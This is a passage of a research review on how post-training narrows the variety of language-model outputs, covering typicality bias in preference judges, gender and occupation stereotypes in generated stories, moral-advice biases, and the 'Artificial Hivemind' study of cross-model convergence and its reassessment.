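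They then sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and tested them with five base models. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in 52–62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. One of these datasets, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by GPT-4, so the tendency extends beyond human judges.

This is good evidence that judges and base models favour some of the same text, but weaker evidence of bias, because a predictable answer may also be better written. The four extra datasets have no separate score for correctness, and even in HelpSteer two equally correct answers may differ in clarity or completeness.

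The size of the effect on a trained model is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of *n* tokens, their estimate therefore implies a power of 1 + α/(*n*β). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, this is about 2.1 for a five-token answer, which turns a 60/40 split into 70/30, but only 1.06 for a 100-token answer, which hardly changes the split. The measurements are evidence of a push towards typical answers, but they do not establish a power as high as 5 for whole stories or essays.

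### When judges disagree

Answers can also become concentrated when no judge prefers familiar ones. Suppose 60% of judges prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, for reasons unrelated to quality. The usual statistical model of preferences, Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a single reward, and the two rewards differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the chatbot starts by giving each answer 50% of the time and β is 0.1, training leads it to give A about 98% of the time. It would match the judges' 60/40 split only if β were 1. Karouzos and colleagues cite Chakraborty and others (2024), who found that this kind of training can amplify majority preferences to near-total dominance.

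With more than two answers, the winner may not be the majority's favourite. Skobelev and colleagues cite a result by Siththaranjan and others (2024) that combining judges with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which each judge gives an answer one point for every alternative ranked below it. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A averages 1.2 points and B 1.4. Most judges prefer A, but B wins because nobody ranks it last. Training towards such a reward favours answers that few people object to, and the model can stop reflecting either group's distinct tastes.

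### Method, data or taste

The current disagreement over causes goes back to Kirk, Mediratta and others (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts, but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction-following. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, cite Kirk and others for the view that supervised fine-tuning does not cause the loss of variety. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, report a similar finding by Liu, who traced the loss to preference optimisation, after which all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40–79% of TruthfulQA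 questions.

Think's loss of 62% at fine-tuning shows that this is not a general rule. The older comparison, by Kirk and others, also used the fine-tuned model as its reference point, so it would have missed any variety already lost in fine-tuning.

Researchers who blame the method disagree about which part of it is at fault. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and holds that the penalty for moving away from the starting model restrains it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that the penalty itself gives majority opinions too much weight. Both can be right, because the penalty rewards variety but also rewards answers that were already likely under the starting model.

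Instruct's loss of 23% at preference optimisation fits these accounts. The reinforcement learning results fit them less well. Olmo 3's version of this stage has no penalty, yet it removed 5% of the original variety from Instruct, added 4% to Think and left RL-Zero with 93%. One likely reason is that checkable rewards are often equal. All correct programs score the same, so the reward doesn't favour one over another.

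Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the training data. Think learned from two teacher models and lost most of its variety at once, whereas Instruct's wider range of sources restored some. This fits Skobelev and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on enough human answers brings a model close to human variety. Fine-tuning copies the variety of its examples, and Think's examples came from two models that had already been through post-training. Some of the 62% may therefore be narrowing that Think inherited from them.

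But nobody has varied the number of teachers while holding everything else fixed. Instruct and Think differ in format and subject matter as well as in sources. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the similar end points, 38% and 34%, as a sign that data determines when variety disappears and the training objective determines how much is left. The two models may instead end up alike because Instruct began as a copy of the fine-tuned Think model.

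How often something appears in the training data can also be a poor guide to how often it appears in the output. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, including an Olmo model, using prompts such as "Write a story". Just over half contained the word "lighthouse", and 88% contained at least one of 11 words, among them the names Elias, Mara and Elara. They searched the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data and found these words in only 3,053, or under 4%.

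The share rose from 3.0% in the fine-tuning data to 8.0% among the preferred answers for preference optimisation and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and so towards the harmless lighthouse keeper, but they have not tested this. A simpler possibility is that the share of lighthouses is much higher than 4% among stories written for open-ended requests. Many of the training stories are fan fiction about particular characters, so the model learns little from them about what to write when a user asks for nothing in particular.

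The judges' taste probably affected Olmo 3 only indirectly. Some of Instruct's preference pairs come from GPT judges, which may favour familiar text, as people do. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure α for these pairs, so we cannot tell how much of the 23% comes from typicality, from averaging over different tastes or from a real difference in quality.

### Training for variety

Users can't always undo the narrowing by raising the temperature. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, when asked to choose evenly among several options, post-trained models picked the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the top option's score was more than 14 points ahead of the others, which means odds of over a million to one at a temperature of 1 and still about 1,100 to one at a temperature of 2.

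Several groups have therefore changed the training. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the usual method but selects the training pairs differently. The model writes a pool of answers to each prompt. The preferred answer in each pair is rare and high-quality, and the rejected answer is common and low-quality. This made the attributes of invented characters 45.6% more varied and stories 81% more varied, while the answers won about as many quality comparisons as those from standard training. The gains may well differ for other models and tasks.

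*Creative Preference Optimization* adds rewards for novelty, diversity and surprise. Its training data includes more than 200,000 human responses and ratings from psychological tests of creativity, and the resulting models beat GPT-4o in automatic and human evaluations. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that a narrower method, which targets overused phrases, suppressed about 90% of them with a loss of quality below 1%.

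Other proposals change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good but unlikely answers by just enough to cancel the starting model's preference. In the 60/40 example with β at 0.1, the less likely answer gets a bonus of 0.1 × log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.04, and ideal training then produces a 50/50 split. They report more variety with no loss of quality in both language models and a model that designs molecules. The method requires a way to decide which answers are good, which is easier for a mathematics problem than for a poem.

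Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into its two parts and weight them separately. If *a* is the weight on variety and *b* the weight on staying close to likely answers, the ideal result is proportional to π_ref^(*b*/*a*) × exp(*r*/*a*). Ordinary training sets the two weights equal. Doubling *a* alone takes the square root of the starting probabilities, so 60/40 becomes 55/45. It also weakens the effect of the reward. When *a* is 0.1, a reward 0.3 lower cuts an answer's odds to 5% of their starting value. When *a* is 0.2, it cuts them only to 22%, before counting the flatter starting probabilities. The model therefore gives more bad answers as variety increases.

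In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues aim to match a whole range of valid answers instead of finding the best one. They assembled more than 40 datasets in which the right output is a distribution, such as the differing judgements of a group of people, and trained models to infer that distribution from examples in the prompt. They assess whether a model adapts to those examples, covers the valid answers and produces each one at the right frequency. They report that the method often improves on both base models and ordinary assistants, including on datasets held out of training. Base models already matched distributions better than assistants did but, as Sorensen notes in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, they follow instructions poorly, which makes them less usable.

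## Gender and occupation: whether models exaggerate the stereotypes they learn

The measures of variety show that Olmo 3's answers became more alike, but not which people or viewpoints became rarer. One way to find out is to have a model write stories about workers and compare the share of women among its fictional nurses or carpenters with labour statistics.

### Olmo 3's fictional workers

Gadhia and colleagues tested four versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, and the assistant after each stage of fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. They asked each version for stories of up to 300 words about someone in one of 15 occupations, with or without a university education. They either stated the person's gender or left it out and asked the model to fill in missing details, giving name, gender and ethnicity as examples. They collected 9,600 stories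 in each of these two settings, at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0.

A separate language model then classified each story's main character as male, female or neither. In a check on the stories whose prompts specified a gender, its labels matched the prompt 90.5% of the time.

Post-training made Olmo 3 choose women more often when it had to pick a gender. The odds of choosing a woman (the probability of a woman divided by that of a man) were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model made half of its artists women, these ratios would raise the share to 70%, 73% and 76%. The rise over the base model is clear, but it is less certain that each stage added to the one before, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (1.7–3.1, 1.7–4.7 and 2.1–4.6).

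Women were also more common in the stories than in the American workforce of 2025, except in the most male-dominated occupations. Post-training widened this gap, but the base model already gave women a higher share than the labour statistics do in nearly all of the 84 occupations checked. In contrast, Thaler and colleagues found that the older OLMo base model under-represented women. The two studies used different prompts and occupations, so a change in the training text is only one possible reason for the difference.

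Occupation still mattered far more than the stage of training. If half of the artists were women, 89% of secretaries would be women under the fitted odds, but only 0.6% of carpenters. Multiplying the carpenters' odds by 3.14 would raise their share to only 1.9%. This statistical model applies the same multiplier to every occupation, so it cannot show whether the stereotypes grew or shrank. Gadhia and colleagues therefore compared the shares occupation by occupation, and found that male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have female characters.

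In the setting with a stated gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations of the embedding measure. Post-training increased the variety of stories about men by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations, but increased that of stories about women by at most 0.3. As a result, the final model's stories about women were about half a standard deviation less varied than its stories about men. Counting female and male characters would not reveal this kind of stereotyping.

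The overall rise in variety is surprising, since Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training made Olmo 3's stories much more alike. Gadhia and colleagues used far more detailed prompts and generated a quarter of their stories at a temperature of 0.2, where base models tend to repeat themselves. Either could explain why the results differ. The gap between women and men is easier to trust, because both sets of stories came from the same prompts and temperatures.

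Occupation had more influence than gender on how favourably the stories portrayed people. On a measure of social regard, women in the base model's stories scored 0.20 standard deviations above men. Across all versions, people with a university education scored 0.54 above those without, and teachers scored 2.15 above mechanics.

### Where the extra women come from

Gadhia and colleagues searched the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples for the source of the shift. Words for women, such as "she", "mother" and "queen", occur 2.41 million times and words for men 2.24 million times, a surplus of 7.7%. A model that copied this ratio would make about 52% of its characters women. The researchers conclude that the surplus is too small to explain why the odds more than doubled. Mentions of the 15 occupations in the data refer mostly to men, which should have pushed the model towards male characters.

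A word count cannot fully rule out the training data as a cause. The most relevant examples are probably those in which a user asks for a character without specifying a gender, and the count does not separate these from the rest. Instruct also inherited Think's fine-tuning, and Gadhia and colleagues did not examine the examples used in it. Some of the jump at fine-tuning may also come from a change in prompts between the first two versions, since the base model continued a passage while the assistant followed an instruction.

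For the older OLMo, Thaler and colleagues found a plausible source in the preference data. Preferred and rejected answers both contained more words for men than for women, but the imbalance averaged 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Training towards the preferred answers can therefore push a model towards women even when both sets contain more words for men.

### More women in the same order

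Commercial models have a similar skew. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, to open a story about a character with a given occupation. They collected 75 stories per model for each of 106 occupations and inferred gender from the character's name. This method was 98.8% accurate on 3,000 stories they checked by hand. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only 5. The prompt did not mention gender, so the skew does not depend on a reminder like the one in the Olmo 3 prompts.

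Yet the models ranked the occupations much as people do. Chen and colleagues compared each model's ranking, from most male to most female, with American labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of occupations in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Gemma 2 9B's proportion of male characters was on average 28 percentage points below the male share of the workforce and 34 below the ratings, but roughly 81% of pairs were in the same order as in the workforce (tau of 0.61) and 85% in the same order as in the ratings (tau of 0.69).

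An invented example shows how a model can overcorrect the average and keep the ranking. The figures are shares of women.

| Occupation | Training text | Workforce | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Engineer | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Teacher | 50% | 70% | 92% |
| Nurse | 70% | 86% | 98% |
| Average | 33% | 45% | 58% |

On average, the share of women is 13 points higher in the model's output than in the workforce and 25 points higher than in its training text, so the model seems to overcorrect. The ranking of the four jobs is unchanged. The gap between mechanics and nurses is 96 points in the model's output, compared with 82 in the workforce and 68 in the text, so by that measure the model amplifies the stereotype. For engineers alone, however, it appears to weaken the stereotype, because 40% is closer to an even split than 20% or 10%.

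An even split between men and women is a common baseline. By Thaler and colleagues' figures, the share of women in an occupation was on average 25 percentage points away from 50% in the pretraining text and 35 points away in the base model's output. Fine-tuning reduced the distance to 21 points. Preference training raised it to 25 points, the same as in the pretraining text, but the imbalance now mostly favoured women.

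Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025), in *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, also treated equality as the ideal, but reversed the question by asking five Llama-family models to suggest jobs for a friend who had just been laid off, varying the friend's pronouns and country. Across 300,000 requests, the instruction-tuned models came closest to giving every group the same mix of jobs. The size of the improvement is uncertain. In English, the untuned Llama 3 gave only about 7,800 suggestions, compared with 281,000 from its tuned version, and small samples look uneven by chance when divided among 25 countries and four sets of pronouns.

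Chen and colleagues audited ten models and found that all of them agreed more closely with the ratings than with the labour statistics. They interpret this as a sign that models reflect beliefs about jobs more than the actual workforce. For GPT-4o the difference was small (0.57 against 0.54). The labour statistics group some jobs that the ratings separate, such as writer and author, which may explain part of the difference.

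Chen and colleagues attribute the extra women to post-training, because GPT-2 XL, which predates the widespread use of post-training, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. But training data and model size also changed in the several years between GPT-2 XL and the newer models. The two Olmo studies are better evidence that post-training contributes, because they follow one model through its training. Results from the Olmo 3 base model, before post-training, show that post-training need not be the only cause.

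### Younger women and older men

Age offers a simpler baseline, since the American census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. However, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that women appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Among celebrities with known ages, the gap was 3.3 years on Wikipedia and 6.5 years on the film database IMDb.

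Nine language models trained on online text had the same association. In GPT-2 Large, social roles more strongly linked with men were also more strongly linked with old age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles.

The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They supplied 16 female and 16 male names, chosen so that the two sets were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. Applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those with men's names. When ChatGPT scored the résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants did better, and men gained 0.04 points more per year of age than women did. Over 30 years that difference adds up to 1.2 points, which is small but could matter in a close ranking. Young women scored higher than young men.

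The age gap in ChatGPT's résumés is an exaggeration compared with the census, which shows no such gap in the workforce, but not clearly an exaggeration compared with what people believe. Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 459 Americans, some of whom estimated the average age in various occupations without seeing pictures of workers. Those who thought an occupation was mostly female put its average age 2.15 years lower than those who thought the same occupation was mostly male. This gap is larger than the one in the résumés, although the two do not measure quite the same thing. Among participants who had searched for images of the occupations, the gap was 0.84 years wider.

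Audits of hiring decisions have found bias in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues cite Nghiem and others (2024), who found that models choosing the best candidate from lists of names favoured white men. Gadhia and colleagues cite Wang and others (2024), who found that commercial models favoured women when ranking résumés in several industries. A model that writes many women into its stories may still treat real applicants differently, so stories and hiring decisions need separate tests.

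### Moral advice compared with people's

Researchers can also use people as the baseline directly by giving them the same questions as the models. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), later published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The four models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models were more altruistic than people in the nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In the other 13, which set the benefits of an act against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing) than people did.

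A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to separate this preference from a habit of answering "no". For example, a model might answer "no" 80% of the time to "Should I report my colleague?" and 60% of the time to "Should I keep quiet?" It favours keeping quiet in 80% of cases under the first wording and 40% under the second, or 60% on average, which is a modest omission bias. It also says "no" 70% of the time overall, so its advice partly depends on how the user phrases the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found both biases in most models. They found them again in a third study, with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The models' omission bias amplifies a human tendency, but the participants did not share the preference for "no".

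Oh and Demberg (2025) warn in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that such results can depend on trivial features of the prompt. In the tests they examined, replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and they conclude that earlier findings on models' moral judgements do not hold up. Rewording the dilemmas addresses part of this objection, because an omission bias that appears with both wordings is not just a preference for one word. But the size of the bias probably varies with the format.

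These biases again seem to come from post-training. The chat version of Llama 3.1 had both, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. So fine-tuning does not always produce the biases, and what the model learns to imitate matters. According to Dolan, Maier concludes that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such problems. A cautious "no" may look sensible to someone who sees only one wording of the question.

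### Do models get worse with each generation?

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from research of this kind. They argue that models amplify human bias, that many biases grow with each new generation of models, and that alignment training teaches models to give the unbiased answer without removing the underlying association.

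*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports the last point. It reports that models can pass tests that ask about prejudice openly and still show it in indirect tests. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe a similar result for dialect, from a study by Hofmann and others (2024) that gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. When asked directly, the models described African Americans in positive terms. But they were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to low-status jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

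That study is the commentary's only evidence on dialect, and the models in it are now several generations old. The commentary therefore cannot show whether this prejudice has persisted, disappeared or worsened in current models.

The best evidence that newer models do worse comes from a hiring game. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models fill 40 vacancies, one after another, with members of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The jobs fell into four classes and included doctors and janitors. Every hire had a 90% chance of success whatever the group or job, but the models were given only the result of each choice. A model that hired a successful Tufa doctor could keep hiring Tufa doctors and never get evidence that members of the other groups were just as likely to succeed.

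Wu and colleagues measured the resulting segregation as 2 minus the average entropy, in bits, of each group's spread over the four job classes. A score of 0 means every group is spread evenly, and 2 means each group works in a single class. Random hiring scored 0.25, people who had played the same game scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. These scores are roughly equivalent to spreading each group evenly over 3.4, 2.2 and 1.5 classes, respectively.

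The training text cannot easily explain this, because the groups are fictional and their jobs mostly varied between runs about as much as they did with human players. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception, as its choices were more consistent between runs when it did not write out its reasoning. The names or their order may have had some influence there.

Segregation did not reduce the players' successful hires, because any choice was equally likely to succeed, and a player told only to maximise successful hires had little to gain from experimenting. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, the models spread the groups more evenly, though most still segregated them more than random hiring would. Asking the models to value diversity as well as successful hires was the most reliable remedy.

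Models may also pick up biases from text that describes them. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) found that GPT-4o and a Qwen model followed reports of other people's behaviour even when those reports clearly revealed nothing about what the people preferred. The paper suggests that scientific papers about human biases could therefore become self-fulfilling when models learn from them.

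Models can therefore show biases that are absent from human preferences, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues are right that cleaner data would not remove all of them. They also claim that models amplify bias, typically showing larger effects than both the training data and the people who produced it. This claim is harder to assess because it involves two comparisons. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models only with people. Thaler and colleagues had the training text, and found that the base model exaggerated the text's skew against women while the later versions reversed it.

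The claim about generations has mixed support. In the hiring game, newer and larger models segregated the groups more within every family tested. Claude Sonnet 4's segregation score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, whose score was close to what random hiring would produce. But these two models differ in size as well as age. Wu and colleagues also note that newer models do better on standard tests of social bias.

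The audit of 106 occupations suggests that stereotyping does not steadily worsen in newer or larger models. Between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rank agreement with human stereotypes stayed at 0.64, while the average gap between the model and the workforce shrank from 23 to 20 points. Among the three sizes of Gemma 2, agreement with stereotypes was 0.74 for the smallest, 0.69 for the middle and 0.72 for the largest.

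Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute the growth of bias partly to a loop in which people adopt a model's bias and their decisions then enter the next model's training data. They cite a hiring experiment for the first step but no study of the second. The hiring game is the clearest case of newer models being more biased, but it isn't evidence for the second step either. Its groups are invented, so people's biased decisions about them are very unlikely to have reached the training data, and the increase very likely has another cause.

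## The "Artificial Hivemind" study and its reassessment: whether different models give the same answers

Chen and colleagues audited ten models from several companies, yet all ranked occupations roughly as people do. If models also agree on jokes, advice and ideas, a user who finds one chatbot repetitive will gain little by switching to another. *Artificial Hivemind*, which Jiang and colleagues first posted in October 2025, is the largest test of whether models agree on such things.

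### Questions without a single right answer

Jiang and colleagues started with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They kept short, inoffensive English queries and had GPT-4o separate those with one good answer from those with several. This left 26,070 open-ended queries, such as "Write a May the 4th joke" and "Name one meaning of life". About 58% asked for creative writing and 15% for brainstorming.

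To check that the queries were open-ended, they showed 100 of them to three people each. A majority agreed that 89 were. But in about 19% of the individual judgements, the query had fewer than three reasonable answers, so some similarity between answers is to be expected.

The researchers then put 100 representative queries to more than 70 models, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. They measured embedding similarity (closeness in meaning, with 1 as the maximum). When one model answered the same query repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases in the main analysis, and in about 70% on average across the full list of models. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

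Rewording a query made little difference to how similar the answers were. In a further test with 30 queries and 42 models, the average similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to different wordings of the same request. People who phrase the same request differently may therefore still get much the same reply.

The best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues plotted 50 answers from each of 25 models and reported "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

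### Judges that misrank equally good answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automatic judges can detect when several answers are equally good. They collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences, 25 for each item, and compared them with scores from 56 language models (based on how predictable each answer was), six reward models (which score answers during preference optimisation) and four language models acting as judges. The scores matched the average human rating less well when people considered the answers similar in quality or when the raters disagreed with one another.

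Some of this drop would occur with any imperfect judge. Suppose that human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and that a judge's score is the human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings is then 0.89 over all answers, but only 0.51 among answers whose human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. The result does not necessarily mean that judges are especially bad at open-ended questions.

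Even random errors can reduce variety, however, because preference optimisation magnifies small differences in reward.

### One dominant metaphor and a long tail

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published a reassessment of the study. They collected 9,000 new metaphors about time and 11 other topics from 15 newer models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They also reanalysed original answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared.

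The reassessment first examined the plot with two clusters. A flat plot can show only two of the many directions in which embeddings vary. In the new data, the two main directions captured 25–41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and capturing 90% took 60 to 110 directions. Even on the flat plot, the time metaphors formed about six visible groups.

Three clustering methods, applied to many more dimensions, also found more than two groups. On the original answers about time, they found 4, 5 and more than 40 groups. These counts differ too much for any of them to be reliable, but none supports describing the answers as just two clusters.

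In the most informative check, a language model, Claude Fable 5, read the time metaphors and recorded what each one compared time to, without using embeddings. In the new data, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the original data, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. Both sets also included many comparisons that appeared only rarely.

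The original description was wrong, but the corrected one makes the answers look more alike. Of the 617 new answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, so two of them picked at random would both use a river 72% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated. They dispute the second cluster because, if there is a long tail of alternatives instead, a better prompt could draw them out.

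The topic of time is also an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim. Of the 12 topics, it produced the least variety within models and the third least across all the models' answers combined. Across all topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify.

### A stricter comparison

*Artificial Hivemind* uses 0.8 as its main threshold for convergence and compares its results with answers to unrelated queries, which almost never reach it. Schaeffer and colleagues use a stricter baseline of paired answers that give different ideas in response to the same query. They identified such pairs by clustering the embeddings of answers to 50 queries and by having a language model label the ideas in answers to 15.

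Of these pairs, 32% exceeded 0.8 by the first method and 20% by the second. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-query pairs exceeded 0.8 under one sampling setting, and at least as many did under the other. Pairs of model answers therefore still pass the threshold about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

This does not show that models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the comparison pairs for having different ideas, so any group in which some members share an idea would tend to exceed that baseline, probably including people writing metaphors about time. The baseline could also be too high, because it comes from model answers, which may share a style that makes them more similar.

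Another of the original measurements more directly tests whether different models give the same answers. For each query, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and took the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. They would all come from one model if each model gave a distinct kind of answer, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model answered, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate. The observed average falls between the two, so the models' answers clearly overlap but still differ from model to model.

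Embedding similarity is only a rough guide to what readers consider different. Jain and colleagues had 11 people judge whether the answers in each of 105 pairs differed meaningfully. Embedding distance correlated with the majority's judgement at 0.78, while ratings from language models told which differences matter for each kind of task correlated at 0.90 to 0.94. The study is small, but it suggests that embeddings detect much, but not all, of the variety people notice.

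The problem seems to persist in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model, close to the original result.

### What the revised paper changes

In a revised version issued on 6 October 2026, Jiang and colleagues describe the time metaphors as forming "two visually prominent regions" instead of two primary clusters. They also acknowledge that the comparison with unrelated queries is "not a matched baseline".

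The revision also takes a softer position on remedies. The first version concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", while the revision calls remedies that leave the trained model unchanged "an important part of the solution".

The main similarity figures remain in the paper, and the abstract still reports a "pronounced Artificial Hivemind effect". An appendix still describes the river and the weaver as a clear pattern, but the labelled answers do not support this.

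### How varied are people?

Neither the study nor its reassessment has a human baseline for these queries. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one for three of them, but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People may also often compare time to a river, since the comparison goes back to Heraclitus.

The closest substitute comes from Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, who gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people:

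- **Alternative uses:** list creative uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of trousers.
- **Forward flow:** begin with a word such as "candle" and keep writing the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 words.
- **Divergent association:** name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

The researchers converted each person's or model's answers to a task into one embedding, then compared every pair of people and every pair of models. For the statistical tests, they used only one model from each of seven developers so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity.

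*Large language models are homogeneously creative*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026, found that individual models were at least as original as people, but that the models' answers were much more alike than people's. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the format of the answers. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's.

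Some participants may have used a chatbot without saying so. This would probably have made the human answers more alike, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

This is good evidence that models have a narrower range of ideas than people on short creative tasks. Wenger and Kenett chose lists of words and uses because stories would have made it hard to separate similar content from similar style. That makes the comparison cleaner but less applicable to chat. The findings are most relevant to brainstorming and less relevant to poems, essays or personal advice. Real users also add details about their own lives, which should make the answers differ more.

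An earlier comparison was more favourable to the models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can't handle creative tasks* (2024) reports that ten answers from one model were collectively as creative as the work of eight to ten people. Beyond that, matching each additional person took two more answers. A single user who asks for ten ideas may therefore lose little by using a model, but a large number of people who use the same one could lose much more.

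### Asking for several answers at once

The dispute over remedies began when Jiang and colleagues tried and failed to make responses more varied with min-p sampling, which discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. The method is meant to let operators raise the temperature without getting nonsense. With the fraction at 0.1 and the temperature at 2.0, 81% of pairs of responses to the same query still had a similarity above 0.7. Jiang and colleagues took this as a reason to look for solutions in training.

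Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method, min-p, reveals little about others, and that Jiang and colleagues had not shown that any change in training would work better. Some of Schaeffer's group had previously reanalysed human ratings collected by min-p's developers and found no evidence that the method increases variety.

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt instead. A user might ask for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then have a program draw one using those probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, the draw has about 4.1 effective choices, meaning it is as varied as a draw from about 4.1 equally likely jokes. The idea is that post-training favours the most typical answer to a request, and a typical answer to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a list of different jokes.

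Zhang and colleagues report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as it was with direct prompting, without reducing factual accuracy or safety, and that more capable models gained more.

The probabilities may contribute little to this. On simple questions with several valid answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers after the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92% and 89%. Most of the benefit may come from writing the answers together, since the model can then avoid repeating answers already on the list.

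Other prompts ask for only one answer, but an unusual one. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five such rewordings on their 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach.

The table compares the plain prompt with the most effective rewordings. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the answers' embeddings spread over.

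| Measure | Plain prompt | Most effective rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within a model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank between models' average answers | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Effective rank of all answers together | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Share of the most common idea | 48% | 34–35% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Answers with no classifiable idea | 20% | 39–45% |

The rewordings clearly spread the embeddings further apart and made the most common idea less dominant. The small rise in the number of ideas could be due to chance, and the increase in unclassifiable answers makes it harder to interpret. Some of the extra spread may therefore come from new wording instead of new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the metaphors were any good.

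Prompts that specify what should differ may make answers more varied. Jain and colleagues used their classification of tasks to write prompts that ask for the kind of variety suited to each task, such as different themes for a poem. For the time metaphor, these prompts increased the area the answers covered on a two-dimensional plot by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5, depending on the model. Such a plot leaves out most of the variation, so the size of the gain is uncertain. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that varying the language a model reasons in also widens its range of answers.

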